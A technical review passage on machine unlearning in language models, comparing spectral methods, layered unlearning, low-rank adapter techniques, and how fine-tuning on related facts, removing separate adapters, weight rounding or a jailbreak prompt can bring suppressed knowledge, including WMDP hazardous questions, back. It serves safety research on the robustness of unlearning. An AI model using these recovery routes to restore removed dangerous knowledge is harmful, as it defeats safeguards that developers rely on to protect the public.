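A relearner who knows how RepSelect works could aim at the minor directions. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi tried this by removing the top 512 directions from the relearning gradient and training only in what remained. The answer probability rose to 2.7%, less than the 3.8% that ordinary fine-tuning achieved. They also prove that if the relearning update is proportional to the forget gradient, the share of its energy outside the top $k$ directions is

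$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

and that only this share can interfere with a change confined to the remaining directions. The result applies to one matrix at a time. A relearner doesn't have to cancel the unlearning change, though, and could restore the answers by a new route through other directions or layers.

### A method that drops the weak directions

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, by Bai, Zheng and colleagues, seems to recommend the opposite. Its method, spectral saliency unlearning (SSU), keeps only the strongest singular directions of each gradient (the top 20% on Llama-2-7B).

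However, RepSelect ranks directions by the forget gradient alone, while SSU ranks them by the sum of the forget and retain gradients, where a direction can be weak because two large terms cancel. Bai and colleagues quantify this cancellation with the cosine between the two gradients along a singular direction. If the sum is at most a fraction $\rho$ of their combined size, the cosine is at most $2\rho^2 - 1$. At $\rho = 0.1$ the bound is $-0.98$, so the two gradients point in almost exactly opposite directions.

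The invented numbers below show where SSU and RepSelect would differ if both gradients had the same singular directions, SSU dropped singular values below 2, and RepSelect damped those above 5.

| Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Sum | SSU | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −49 | 1 | drops | damps |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | keeps | keeps |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | keeps | damps |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | drops | keeps |

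They agree on the first row, a strong direction that forget and retain text share, and on the second, a moderate direction specific to the forget set. They disagree on the third and fourth. How often these kinds of direction occur in a language model is an empirical question, but the overlap between forget and retain activations suggests that the first kind may be common.

A later variant of RepSelect takes the SVD of the retain gradient and divides by the squares of its singular values, so it damps most strongly the directions that matter most for retain text. In most comparisons, it worked as well as the original or better. For facts about real people in Qwen3.5-9B, the answer probability after relearning was 23.8%, compared with 37.5% when the same squared damping used the forget gradient. Overlap with retain text may therefore matter more than dominance in the forget set.

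The tests of SSU also measured forgetting and general usefulness rather than resistance to relearning. On TOFU's 1% forget set, adding SSU to the best existing method of its type raised a combined forgetting score from 0.916 to 0.960. The average of forgetting and general usefulness rose for the 1% and 10% forget sets and fell slightly for the 5% set. Bai and colleagues did not run a relearning test on these models, so changes along strong directions could give the best balance immediately after unlearning and still be the quickest to reverse.

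The experiments also edit different matrices. In language models, SSU filtered directions only in the attention matrices, while RepSelect and MLP Breaking change the feed-forward matrices. The conflict is therefore unproven, and a relearning test on SSU's models would be the obvious way to settle it.

### A shared inhibitor

Variance explains how fast a direction recovers, but not why training on the facts in T brings back unrelated facts in V, as Deeb and Roger found. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that unlearning adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that detects the forbidden subject and suppresses every answer about it. Fine-tuning on any part of the forget set would then switch off the inhibitor and bring back the rest. A dominant component would be a natural place for such a mechanism because it is common to most texts on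 the subject, although the paper doesn't make this connection.

Layered unlearning is designed to test this idea by building several inhibitors instead of one. It splits the forget set into parts, say A and B. The first stage unlearns A while treating B as retain data, so the model has to suppress A selectively. The second stage unlearns both. If relearning B removes only the mechanisms that affect B, the inhibitor specific to A should survive.

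In a small classification task with two-dimensional points, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after layered unlearning. The protection worked only in that direction, since relearning A still restored accuracy on B to 96%.

Qian and colleagues then applied the method to the language model Zephyr-7B, with the WMDP questions split into three parts, A, B and C. After ordinary RMU, relearning the last part, C, raised accuracy on A to 43%. With the layered version, accuracy on A was 26%, about the level of guessing. The layered version did no better when A was relearned. Accuracy on C then returned to 50%, compared with 45% for ordinary RMU.

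The protection also depended on the form of the relearning data. Those results came from fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on ordinary text about C instead raised accuracy on A to 36% in the layered model and 50% in the ordinary one, so the layers had made the knowledge harder to recover but had not removed it.

RMU pushes every forget-set token towards the same vector $u$, which could be the shared mechanism. Qian and colleagues tested this by giving each part its own random vector. Relearning C still raised accuracy on A to 40%, so sharing $u$ can't be the main reason that relearning spreads. The layered version with separate vectors held accuracy on A to 25%.

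None of these tests measured the rank or directions of $\Delta W$. An inhibitor could be one direction, or hundreds of directions that fine-tuning reverses together because the same inputs activate them all. The hypothesis would gain support if the weight changes from successive layers used different input directions, and if deleting one layer's directions restored only the part of the forget set covered by that layer.

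## How unlearning with low-rank adapters works

An adapter leaves the unlearning loss as it is but limits what a gradient step can do. The training program can move only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the weight change is $\Delta W = sBA$, with $s = \alpha/r$. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole weight matrix, which full fine-tuning follows directly. The chain rule gives

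$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = s\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = s\,B^{\top} G .$$

A small plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore moves $\Delta W$ by about

$$-\eta s^2\big(G A^{\top}A + B B^{\top} G\big),$$

where full fine-tuning would move it by $-\eta G$. The term with $A$ passes on only the part of the gradient that acts on input directions already present in $A$. The term with $B$ passes on only the part that writes to output directions already present in $B$.

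Since $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts random, the first step acts through only $r$ random input directions, so it can't fully separate inputs that full fine-tuning would. For example, a full gradient step on a forget-set input $x$ doesn't change the layer's output for a perpendicular input of the same length. The first adapter step typically moves that output $1/\sqrt{r}$ times as far as the output for $x$, which is a quarter as far at rank 16 and half as far at rank 4. Later steps can correct this effect as $A$ turns towards more useful directions, especially with a retain loss.

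In *LUNE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the adapter's update as the full gradient projected onto a low-rank subspace. They argue that this largely protects unrelated abilities, which may lie in other directions. But nothing prevents random directions from overlapping with those that matter for performance on the retain set, so low rank alone doesn't guarantee that protection.

### Gradient ascent through a product

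*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) attributes the instability of gradient ascent to its effect on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the unwanted token has probability $p$, each step lowers its logit in proportion to $1-p$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The unwanted token's logit therefore falls faster as the token becomes less likely.

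An adapter can make this worse, because the gradient of each thin matrix contains the other matrix as a factor. If $G$ stayed constant, full fine-tuning would change the weights at a constant speed. In an adapter, a larger $B$ makes $A$ grow faster and a larger $A$ makes $B$ grow faster, so their product would grow exponentially under plain gradient steps. Adam limits how far each entry can move per step, but if both matrices grow steadily, their product still eventually grows with the square of the number of steps.

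In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) measured such growth in Phi-1.5B, a small language model, with rank-4 adapters and TOFU's 10% forget set. Under gradient difference, the gradient's size rose to about $10^5$ within 1,000 steps.

Cha and colleagues tested unlearning on GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, using 32 memorized passages of 200 tokens as the forget set. They counted unlearning as successful if, within 20 passes through the data, the model reproduced these passages less well than text it had never seen. Gradient difference with an ordinary adapter was sometimes too slow to meet this criterion. Training for longer or at a higher learning rate achieved the forgetting but made the models much worse at reasoning and dialogue.

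### The inverted hinge loss

To replace the gradient-ascent term, Cha and colleagues propose the inverted hinge loss. Let $q$ be the probability of the likeliest token other than the unwanted one. For each token position, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p - q .$$

It lies between 0 and 2, so training can't push it down forever. Gradient descent on it lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to $p(1-p+q)$ and raises the runner-up's in proportion to $q(1+p-q)$. Any other token with probability $p_v$ moves in proportion to $p_v(p-q)$, which is upward while the unwanted token still leads and downward afterwards. (The paper prints this last derivative with an extra $-1$. That can't be right, because the changes across all tokens must add up to zero.)

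If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.05$ at the start, the downward push on the unwanted token is 0.135, similar to the 0.1 under gradient ascent. Once $p$ has fallen to 0.001 and $q$ has risen to 0.8, the push is 0.002, compared with 0.999 under gradient ascent.

The runner-up still gets an upward push of 0.16 at that point, and training keeps raising its probability until it is close to 1. The model therefore learns to predict a replacement for the unwanted token with confidence, whereas a model that had never seen the text might be unsure what comes next.

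### Starting the adapter from part of the original weights

With an ordinary adapter, the inverted hinge loss was more stable but slow. Cha and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the adapter starts from random values, so they initialize it with the part of $W$ that seems most important for the forget set. They call this Fisher-weighted initialization, or FILA.

FILA first estimates each weight's Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the prediction loss with respect to that weight. A high value means that small changes to the weight strongly affect the model's predictions. Dividing the forget-set value by the retain-set value gives a relative importance for each weight. To keep the computation cheap, FILA gives every weight in a row the same importance, the square root of the sum of the row's relative values. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these row importances.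 The method then has three steps:

1. Take the SVD of $DW$ and keep its top $r$ directions, $USV^{\top}$.
2. Start the adapter at $B^* = D^{-1}US^{1/2}$ and $A^* = S^{1/2}V^{\top}$.
3. Replace the frozen matrix $W$ with $W - B^*A^*$.

The model's behaviour doesn't change at this point, because the adapter adds back exactly what the last step removed. After training, the total change is $BA - B^*A^*$, so its rank can be as high as $2r$, or 32 for a rank-16 adapter.

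The table shows results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with rank-16 adapters. Extraction measures how much of the forgotten passages the model still reproduces, and reasoning is its average accuracy on nine tests. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Every method in the table also used a retain loss.

| Weights trained | Method | Passes | Extraction | Reasoning | Perplexity |
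|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | – | 67.6% | 49.8% | 11.5 |
| All | Gradient difference | 12.8 | 2.2% | 48.4% | 10.8 |
| All | Inverted hinge | 7.6 | 0.7% | 48.4% | 11.0 |
| Adapter | Gradient difference | 19.3 | 1.7% | 45.0% | 31.8 |
| Adapter | Inverted hinge | 20.0 | 1.7% | 47.1% | 14.9 |
| Adapter | Gradient difference + FILA | 7.8 | 1.9% | 44.2% | 54.5 |
| Adapter | Inverted hinge + FILA | 13.0 | 0.5% | 48.3% | 14.7 |

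FILA sped up unlearning with both losses, but it made the damage from gradient difference worse. The update formula suggests that this happens because FILA's starting matrices contain some of the strongest directions of the weighted $W$, which makes both terms of the update large from the first step. Larger updates help a bounded loss reach its goal sooner, but they also make an unbounded loss diverge faster. The table doesn't separate the benefit of choosing directions that matter for the forget set from the benefit of starting with larger matrices.

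In this experiment, full fine-tuning still preserved the model's abilities better than the adapter did under the same loss. Perplexity after the inverted hinge loss was 11.0 with full fine-tuning and 14.7 with the adapter and FILA. The gap also appeared in the smallest model (18.1 against 24.0) and the largest (10.7 against 16.0). However, the adapter runs reduced extraction slightly further in all three models.

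### Bounding the weight change

Garg and colleagues keep gradient difference and limit the adapter instead. They prove that if gradient ascent drives the loss of a feed-forward network to infinity, the logits must grow without limit, and either the last layer's weights or their gradients must too. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a language model whose final normalization and output matrix stay frozen, because those two bound the logits, so the measured growth of the gradients is better evidence of the problem.

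Their remedy is to pass every entry of the adapter's product through a bounded function $\phi$:

$$\Delta W = \phi(BA), \qquad \phi(z) = \tanh z \;\text{ or }\; \sin(100\,z).$$

No entry of the change can then exceed 1 in absolute value. This limit is loose, because 1 is 50 times a weight of 0.02.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the $p$-value from its statistical comparison with a retrained model. A value near 1 means that the test can't tell the two models apart. For Phi-1.5B, rank-4 adapters and the 10% forget set, Garg and colleagues report:

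| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, ordinary adapter | $1.5\times10^{-15}$ | 0.28 |
| Inverted hinge + FILA | $1.4\times10^{-12}$ | 0.51 |
| Gradient difference, tanh | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference, sine | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The original model's utility was also 0.52, so the sine version looks almost ideal, but bounding may not be the whole reason. Garg and colleagues took baseline scores from earlier papers and trained their own adapters at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a quarter of the rate Cha and colleagues used for Phi-1.5B on TOFU. Tanh barely changes small numbers (it turns 0.1 into 0.0997), so its bounding can only have helped if some entries became large during training. If none did, the lower learning rate is a likelier explanation.

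The sine version also isn't low-rank. The matrix on the left below has rank 1, but taking the sine of each entry gives a matrix of rank 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.84&0.91\\0.91&-0.76\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a large matrix, the same operation can raise the rank from 4 to thousands, which is partly why Garg and colleagues chose the sine. Its higher score could therefore come from the bound, the higher rank or the factor of 100, which makes small changes to $B$ and $A$ have a larger effect.

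An adapter can do well on this test without a bound or a higher rank. In the same comparison, an ordinary adapter scored 0.79 with a utility of 0.52 using a forget loss that pushed the model's predictions towards maximum uncertainty, and so also had a natural stopping point.

### How much rank unlearning needs

Several papers varied the adapter rank and reached different conclusions. LUNE trains an adapter on false answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", with the ordinary prediction loss. Forgetting and general usefulness improved as the rank increased to about 16, then levelled off.

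The same group chose rank 8 for another method, presented in *Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). This method computes adapter gradients for several paraphrases of a fact. A separate network, trained on a smaller model, then uses these gradients to estimate the gradient for all the weights, and the method takes one step along that estimate. The adapter's rank therefore limits the information that goes into the estimate, but not the rank of the final weight change. Forgetting improved up to rank 16, the highest tested, but ranks 8 to 12 gave most of the gain with little loss of usefulness.

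*UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* removes knowledge without a forget loss. It replaces the weights of Llama 2 70B with random numbers and trains rank-16 matrices (ranks above 4 were enough) on the unwanted task, one layer at a time. It then removes any directions these matrices share with matrices trained on a similar task, and subtracts what remains from the original model's attention matrices. It is surprising that this works, because directions in a randomly initialized network have no obvious match in the pretrained one.

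Removing the ability to solve grade-school math problems cut accuracy on them from 48.3% to 8.7%, while plain arithmetic accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 95.6%. Without the step that protects shared directions, arithmetic accuracy fell to 63.3%. The protection could also block the removal, as when arithmetic was the target and accuracy fell only to 82.5%.

| Work | What the rank limits | Ranks tried | Result |
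|---|---|---|---|
| *LUNE* | The weight change | 2–32 | Gains up to about 16 |
| *Recover-to-Forget* | Input to the gradient estimate | 2–16 | Most gains by 8–12 |
| *UNLEARN* | The subtracted task matrix | 1–32 | Full effect above 4 |
| Cha and colleagues, with FILA | Half the rank of the change | 4–32 | Small gains on TOFU's 1% set |
| Garg and colleagues, with sine | The stored matrices only | 4–32 | Nearly flat in a 70-billion-parameter model |

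Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the same rank limits different things in different methods. In the sine method, one can infer almost nothing about the number of directions in the weight change from a rank of 4.

The scaling constant $\alpha$ also affects the results. With Adam, the first step changes the layer's output for a forget-set input by an amount proportional to $s \times r$, which equals $\alpha$. LUNE sets $\alpha = r$. If it kept that rule throughout the comparison, the first step changed the output 16 times as much with the rank-32 adapter as with the rank-2 adapter. Some of the gain from higher rank may therefore come from stronger training. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed would remove this initial difference, and comparing final weight changes of equal size would be a stricter test.

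Learning rates and deadlines have a similar effect. An adapter that forgets slowly counts as a failure if training stops after 20 passes, even if a few more would have been enough. Cha and colleagues also found that, at the same rank per matrix, results can depend heavily on which matrices have adapters. Rank-32 adapters on only two of the attention matrices didn't meet their criterion in time, while adding adapters to the feed-forward matrices made success much more common.

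The forget set also matters. Cha and colleagues found that one pass was nearly enough to forget TOFU's 1% set at every rank they tried, but the 5% and 10% sets were much harder to forget without damaging the model. Among the adapters Iofinova and Alistarh tried, rank 128 worked best for forgetting a whole attribute, so no single rank is likely to be right for unlearning in general.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence, comparing a full-size adapter with a low-rank one trained on the same objective. The adapter is a square matrix $U$ that multiplies the output of a feed-forward block. $U$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the output unchanged. The method then changes $U$ almost only along directions that contribute little to retain-set activations, and moves forget-set activations away from values that would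 strengthen the original answers. The low-rank version limits the change in $U$ to rank 16 in Phi-1.5B and rank 32 in Zephyr-7B.

| Model | Version | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5B | Full-size | 34.4% | 41.6% |
| Phi-1.5B | Rank 16 | 35.5% | 41.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | Full-size | 35.4% | 48.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | Rank 32 | 34.5% | 49.3% |

The cap on rank made almost no difference, but neither version forgot very much. Accuracy on the dangerous questions stayed about ten points above guessing, and on TOFU's 5% set both versions had a forget quality below $10^{-6}$. A low-rank adapter can match a full-size one at this level of forgetting, but stronger forgetting might need a higher rank.

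### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

A common claim is that adapters protect a model's other abilities better than full fine-tuning does. LUNE reports that, on four datasets, its adapter kept 93.7% to 95.6% of the model's general performance, compared with 89.4% to 91.5% for full fine-tuning. The adapter also forgot at least as well, suppressing the target answer on 88.5% to 91.8% of prompts, compared with 85.1% to 89.0% for full fine-tuning.

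In another comparison in the same paper, adapters did worse than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues ran an earlier method that also trains only on undesired answers, once with full fine-tuning and once with adapters, keeping other settings the same. The adapter version suppressed the target answer on 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points fewer prompts and kept about one point less of the general performance. Liu and colleagues credit LUNE's better results to design choices such as early stopping and more varied false answers. These choices may explain more of its success than the low rank does.

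*Recover-to-Forget* found, as many people expect, that adapters forget less but preserve more general performance. When each method used a single wording of the fact, the full gradient suppressed the target answer on 79.6% to 84.7% of prompts and the adapter gradient on 62.0% to 68.2%, but the adapter kept three to four points more of the general performance. Averaging the adapter gradient over several paraphrases reduced the gap in forgetting from about 17 points to about 10.

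But full-gradient unlearning also changed the model's behaviour more. On one dataset, the paper's measure of how far general outputs moved from the original model's was 0.091 with the full gradient and 0.031 with the single-wording adapter. (A higher number means a larger shift according to the text, but a smaller one according to a table caption.) A smaller change should make the model forget less and preserve more, whatever the change's rank. Liu and colleagues didn't match the sizes of the changes, so the result can't show that having fewer directions caused the trade-off.

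None of these tests can distinguish suppressing knowledge from removing it. A model that LUNE has trained to answer "Lyon" passes them even if "Paris" is still in its weights.

### Separate and merged adapters

How the developer delivers the adapter can matter more than how well it scored. Wang and colleagues' method keeps the adapter separate and never changes the model's weights. As they note, removing the adapter restores the original computation, and doing so requires no training or knowledge of the forget set.

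In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) vary the adapter's strength from prompt to prompt. They train the adapter to make the model refuse or give random answers. To handle a series of deletion requests, they add a penalty that keeps the directions for each new request perpendicular to those for the previous one. A separate detector sets the adapter's strength by comparing each prompt with the forgotten data, so the model's answers to unrelated prompts barely change. This protects general performance well, but the knowledge stays in the base model by design, and a prompt that the detector misses can retrieve it.

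Both designs can still work if the operator runs the model on its own servers, because users then see only the outputs and can't switch off the adapter. A leak of the base model would undo this protection.

Unlike other separate adapters, FILA also changes the frozen weights. Leaving out its trained adapter gives $W - B^*A^*$, which lacks some of the original model's components. To restore the original $W$, a person would need the starting matrices $B^*$ and $A^*$, or another copy of $W$.

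A merged adapter can't be left out, because the released model has only one set of weights. The adapter of Wang and colleagues could be merged too, by multiplying the last matrix of the feed-forward block (and its bias, if it has one) by $U$. If the change in $U$ has rank 32, the change in that matrix has rank at most 32. Merging adds no protection if the original model is public and the unwanted knowledge came from its original training, since anyone can download that model. It offers more protection when the knowledge came from private fine-tuning and the developer never released the earlier weights.

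## Whether adapters remove knowledge as deeply as full updates

One might expect unlearning with an adapter to be shallow, because training never changes the original weights, so the knowledge stored in them remains and the adapter can only interfere with its use. Abitante and colleagues write that freezing the original weights, $W_0$, preserves the model's base knowledge and shifts the burden of unlearning to the adapter. Liu and colleagues consider this preservation a benefit, because a developer can undo LUNE's changes and reuse the original model.

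The argument holds for a separate adapter but fails once the developer merges the adapter into the model and releases only the merged weights. Those weights are the sum $W_0 + sBA$, and no one can recover $W_0$ or $sBA$ from the sum alone.

Full fine-tuning, like an adapter, produces $W_0$ plus a change. A trainer could freeze $W_0$, add a full-size matrix $D$ that starts at zero, and train only $D$. The loss has the same gradient with respect to $D$ as with respect to the whole matrix, so without weight decay, every step and the final weights would match ordinary full fine-tuning. The cap on the rank of the change distinguishes an adapter from full fine-tuning.

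Freezing does matter for a matrix that has no adapter. Putting adapters only on the attention matrices leaves every feed-forward matrix unchanged, along with any knowledge it holds. But RMU also leaves most of the model unchanged, even though it doesn't limit the rank of its updates.

### A toy memory

A small example shows why the rank of a change doesn't determine its depth. Suppose a matrix stores each fact as a key $k_i$, the activation vector that a question produces, and a value $v_i$, the vector from which later layers produce the answer:

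$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors, then $Wk_j = v_j$, so each question retrieves only its own answer. We also assume that the values are linearly independent unit vectors.

Subtracting $v_1k_1^{\top}$ is a rank-one change that deletes the first fact. The key $k_1$ now retrieves zero, and every other key still retrieves its value. The resulting matrix is the same as if the fact had never been stored, so the deletion meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal.

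Adding $20\,u\,k_1^{\top}$, where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to all the values, is also a rank-one change, but it only blocks the fact. The key $k_1$ now retrieves $v_1 + 20u$. Transformers rescale activation vectors to a standard length before most computations, which would shrink $v_1$ to about 5% of the vector's length, perhaps too little for later layers to use. But $v_1$ is still in the matrix, and removing the part along $u$ recovers it. The blocking change is 20 times as large as the deletion, so a larger change doesn't necessarily remove knowledge more deeply.

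Rank does limit deletion when there are many facts. Deleting 100 facts means subtracting 100 independent pieces $v_ik_i^{\top}$, which takes a change of rank 100. Blocking them takes only rank one, since $20\,u\,(k_1 + \dots + k_{100})^{\top}$ adds $20u$ to all 100 outputs. A rank-16 adapter on this matrix could therefore block all 100 facts but delete at most 16. Full fine-tuning could delete them all, but it might only block them, because the forget losses only train the model to make the answers improbable, and blocking does that too.

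This is a better reason to worry about adapters than the frozen weights are. It is unclear how much this matters in a real model, because the model can spread a fact over many matrices, each with its own adapter.

### When facts share directions

Keys in a real model overlap. Suppose $k_1$ and $k_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and training has adjusted $W$ so that each retrieves exactly its own value. Subtracting $v_1k_1^{\top}$ from $W$ makes $k_2$ retrieve $v_2 - 0.3\,v_1$, which damages the second fact and leaves a trace of the first in its output.

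A different rank-one change avoids both problems. Let

$$\tilde{k}_1 = \frac{k_1 - 0.3\,k_2}{1 - 0.3^2},$$

which has a dot product of 1 with $k_1$ and 0 with $k_2$. Subtracting $v_1\tilde{k}_1^{\top}$ deletes the first fact and leaves the second alone. The price is a slightly larger change, since $\tilde{k}_1$ has length 1.05.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves a general version of this trade-off for two features whose directions in a network have cosine similarity $\rho$. Removing one feature's direction leaves only $1-\rho^2$ of the other's squared contribution. A linear edit that removes one feature and fully preserves the other must amplify some inputs by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This factor is 1.05 at $\rho = 0.3$, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. No such edit exists if the two directions are identical or opposite.

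Blocking a feature's output avoids the damage that removing the feature can do to others. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them, with features A and B in exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction from the compressed numbers more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training only the output side to suppress B left the error on A unchanged, and B's output then scored 0.504 at detecting B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

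However, the network had hidden B without removing it. In a larger set of 100 such networks, restoring a single number, the constant added to B's output, raised the detection score from 0.505 to 0.815. When Samanta and colleagues also let the compression step train, at the same learning rate, the score after restoring that number was only 0.501. The score of a linear probe on the compressed numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, although more flexible probes still found traces of B. In these networks, the depth of forgetting depended on which weights could change. Adapters on every matrix can change parts of the model that full fine-tuning of a few layers leaves fixed.

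Overlap can also explain why retraining on some facts brings back others. Suppose every pair of forget-set keys has a cosine of 0.3 because all of them contain the same topic direction $t$. The rank-one change $20\,u\,t^{\top}$ then blocks every fact on the topic. If a tester retrains on $n$ of the facts until their block is gone, plain gradient descent on the squared error also removes the fraction

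$$\frac{0.3\,n}{0.7 + 0.3\,n}$$

of the block on every other fact. That is 30% after retraining on one fact and 90% after 20. If unlearning had deleted the facts, the same retraining would reveal nothing about the missing values. This is a minimal version of the shared inhibitor that Qian and colleagues proposed, and it behaves the same way whether an adapter or full fine-tuning put it there.

### Rounding the weights

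Operators often save memory by rounding each weight to one of about 16 evenly spaced values, which fit in 4 bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.07, the values are about 0.01 apart, so rounding erases small changes even more easily than in bfloat16. If no weight crossed a rounding boundary, the rounded unlearned model would be identical to the rounded original and would regain all the removed knowledge.

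Some weights do cross a rounding boundary, however. If the weights lie evenly between the grid points, a change of 0.0001 carries about 1% of them across, and each of those moves by a full 0.01. The average change is then about right, but the individual changes are very noisy. For a $4096 \times 4096$ rank-one change with 0.0001 in every entry, the change has a singular value of 0.41, and the noise has none much above 0.13. If the entries had the same size but random signs, the change would have no singular value much above 0.013 and would be hard to distinguish from the noise. A change concentrated in a few singular directions should therefore survive rounding better than one of the same size spread over many. Full fine-tuning may produce concentrated changes too, so this advantage isn't exclusive to adapters.

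Abitante and colleagues tested rounding on Llama-2-7B with MUSE's two collections of text. They unlearned with full fine-tuning and with adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, merged the adapters, and rounded every model to 4 bits. The table shows their results for the Harry Potter books before and after rounding. The verbatim score measures how well the model continues passages from the books, and the knowledge score measures how well it answers questions about them. Lower is better for both. Utility is the question score on the retain set. Leakage compares how well an outsider can recognize the forget set using the unlearned model and using a retrained model, and 0 is ideal.

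| Method | Weights trained | Verbatim | Knowledge | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 99.7 → 94.8 | 47.1 → 36.4 | −57.3 → −60.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | All | 0.0 → 0.0 | 36.3 → 28.8 | −24.0 → −23.7 | 68.7 → 53.8 |
| Gradient difference | Adapter | 0.0 → 0.0 | 37.7 → 26.4 | −3.8 → −3.8 | 61.9 → 53.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | All | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.6 → 23.6 | −24.7 → −25.7 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
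| Gradient ascent + KL | Adapter | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | −3.7 → −5.9 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
| NPO + prediction loss | All | 54.6 → 41.2 | 33.4 → 25.6 | −56.4 → −58.5 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
| NPO + prediction loss | Adapter | 22.7 → 20.3 | 36.6 → 36.6 | −60.1 → −58.9 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| NPO + KL | All | 51.4 → 38.7 | 31.2 → 26.0 | −55.8 → −57.9 | 60.3 → 48.5 |
| NPO + KL | Adapter | 16.8 → 17.0 | 26.5 → 24.3 | −61.3 → −56.9 | 41.8 → 42.0 |

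Rounding did not restore the forgotten material from the books. In the fully fine-tuned models, the verbatim and knowledge scores stayed the same or fell after rounding, as they did in the original model. Abitante and colleagues cite earlier work in which 4-bit rounding did restore forgotten knowledge, but in their own experiments it undid little of the forgetting from full fine-tuning, so adapters had little to prevent.

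Adapters improved forgetting even before rounding, but unevenly. With gradient ascent and a KL term, the knowledge score was 0 with an adapter and 34.6 with full fine-tuning. With NPO and a prediction loss, the model trained with an adapter reproduced fewer passages, but after rounding it answered questions about the books as well as the rounded original model did. On the BBC news articles, models trained with NPO forgot less when an adapter was used. NPO with a prediction loss lowered the verbatim score from 56.9 to 26.9 with full fine-tuning, but only to 46.4 with an adapter.

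The adapters' improvement in leakage was also present before rounding. It appeared only on the books and only with the two gradient-ascent methods. On the news articles, those methods had leakage close to −100 both with adapters and with full updates, and with NPO leakage was worse for the adapters.

After rounding, the adapters' largest benefit was in utility. On the books, the rounded adapter model scored about 8 points higher than the fully fine-tuned one with NPO and a prediction loss, and 6 points higher with gradient ascent and KL. But it scored slightly lower with gradient difference and 6 points lower with NPO and KL. Abitante and colleagues tried 48 combinations of rank, scaling, learning rate and training length for the adapters, which gave them many chances to find a good setting.

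Surviving 4-bit rounding is weak evidence that a weight change removed knowledge deeply. In the toy memory, the change that blocks a fact is 20 times as large as the one that deletes it, so the blocking change would survive much coarser rounding than the deleting one.

Forgetting with adapters can also be fragile. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) switched models unlearned with rank-8 adapters from float16 to bfloat16. Bfloat16's grid is about eight times as coarse as float16's, but near a weight of 0.02 it is still about 80 times finer than the 4-bit grid above. They measured forgetting as the share of answers that left out most of the key details or contradicted the original answer. After the switch, this rate fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO.

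Small changes to the weights may explain this. For Llama-2 on this dataset, Xu and colleagues trained these adapters at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, a twentieth of the lowest rate that Abitante and colleagues used for theirs. The loss mattered as well. Xu and colleagues' own method trains a rank-8 adapter so that the model gives vague but relevant answers, and its forgetting rate rose by 1.4% after the switch. A jailbreak prompt lowered the rate by 5.0% for gradient ascent and 9.1% for NPO but raised it by 6.9% for their method. All three used the same adapter rank, so rank can't explain the differences. The experiment had no full fine-tuning run for comparison.

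### Relearning after both kinds of unlearning

Relearning tests give more direct evidence of how deeply knowledge was removed. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B and checked whether the model could still give their full names. They then retrained it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the same authors, and the other covered the full names of different authors, with questions worded almost like the forgotten ones.

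Retraining on similarly worded questions brought back far more names than retraining on other facts about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, a few retraining steps on the similar questions restored some names, while retraining on the other facts restored none. A model that had never seen the ten authors produced none of their names after either kind of retraining. The pattern held for rank-8 adapters and for full fine-tuning, with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, so unlearning had left names in the weights with both adapters and full fine-tuning.

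Yoon and colleagues trace the recovery to the wording of the answers. Unlearning lowered the probability of the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than that of the names themselves. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then produced the names again. The phrase resembles the shared block in the toy memory, except that the answers share a sentence pattern instead of a topic.

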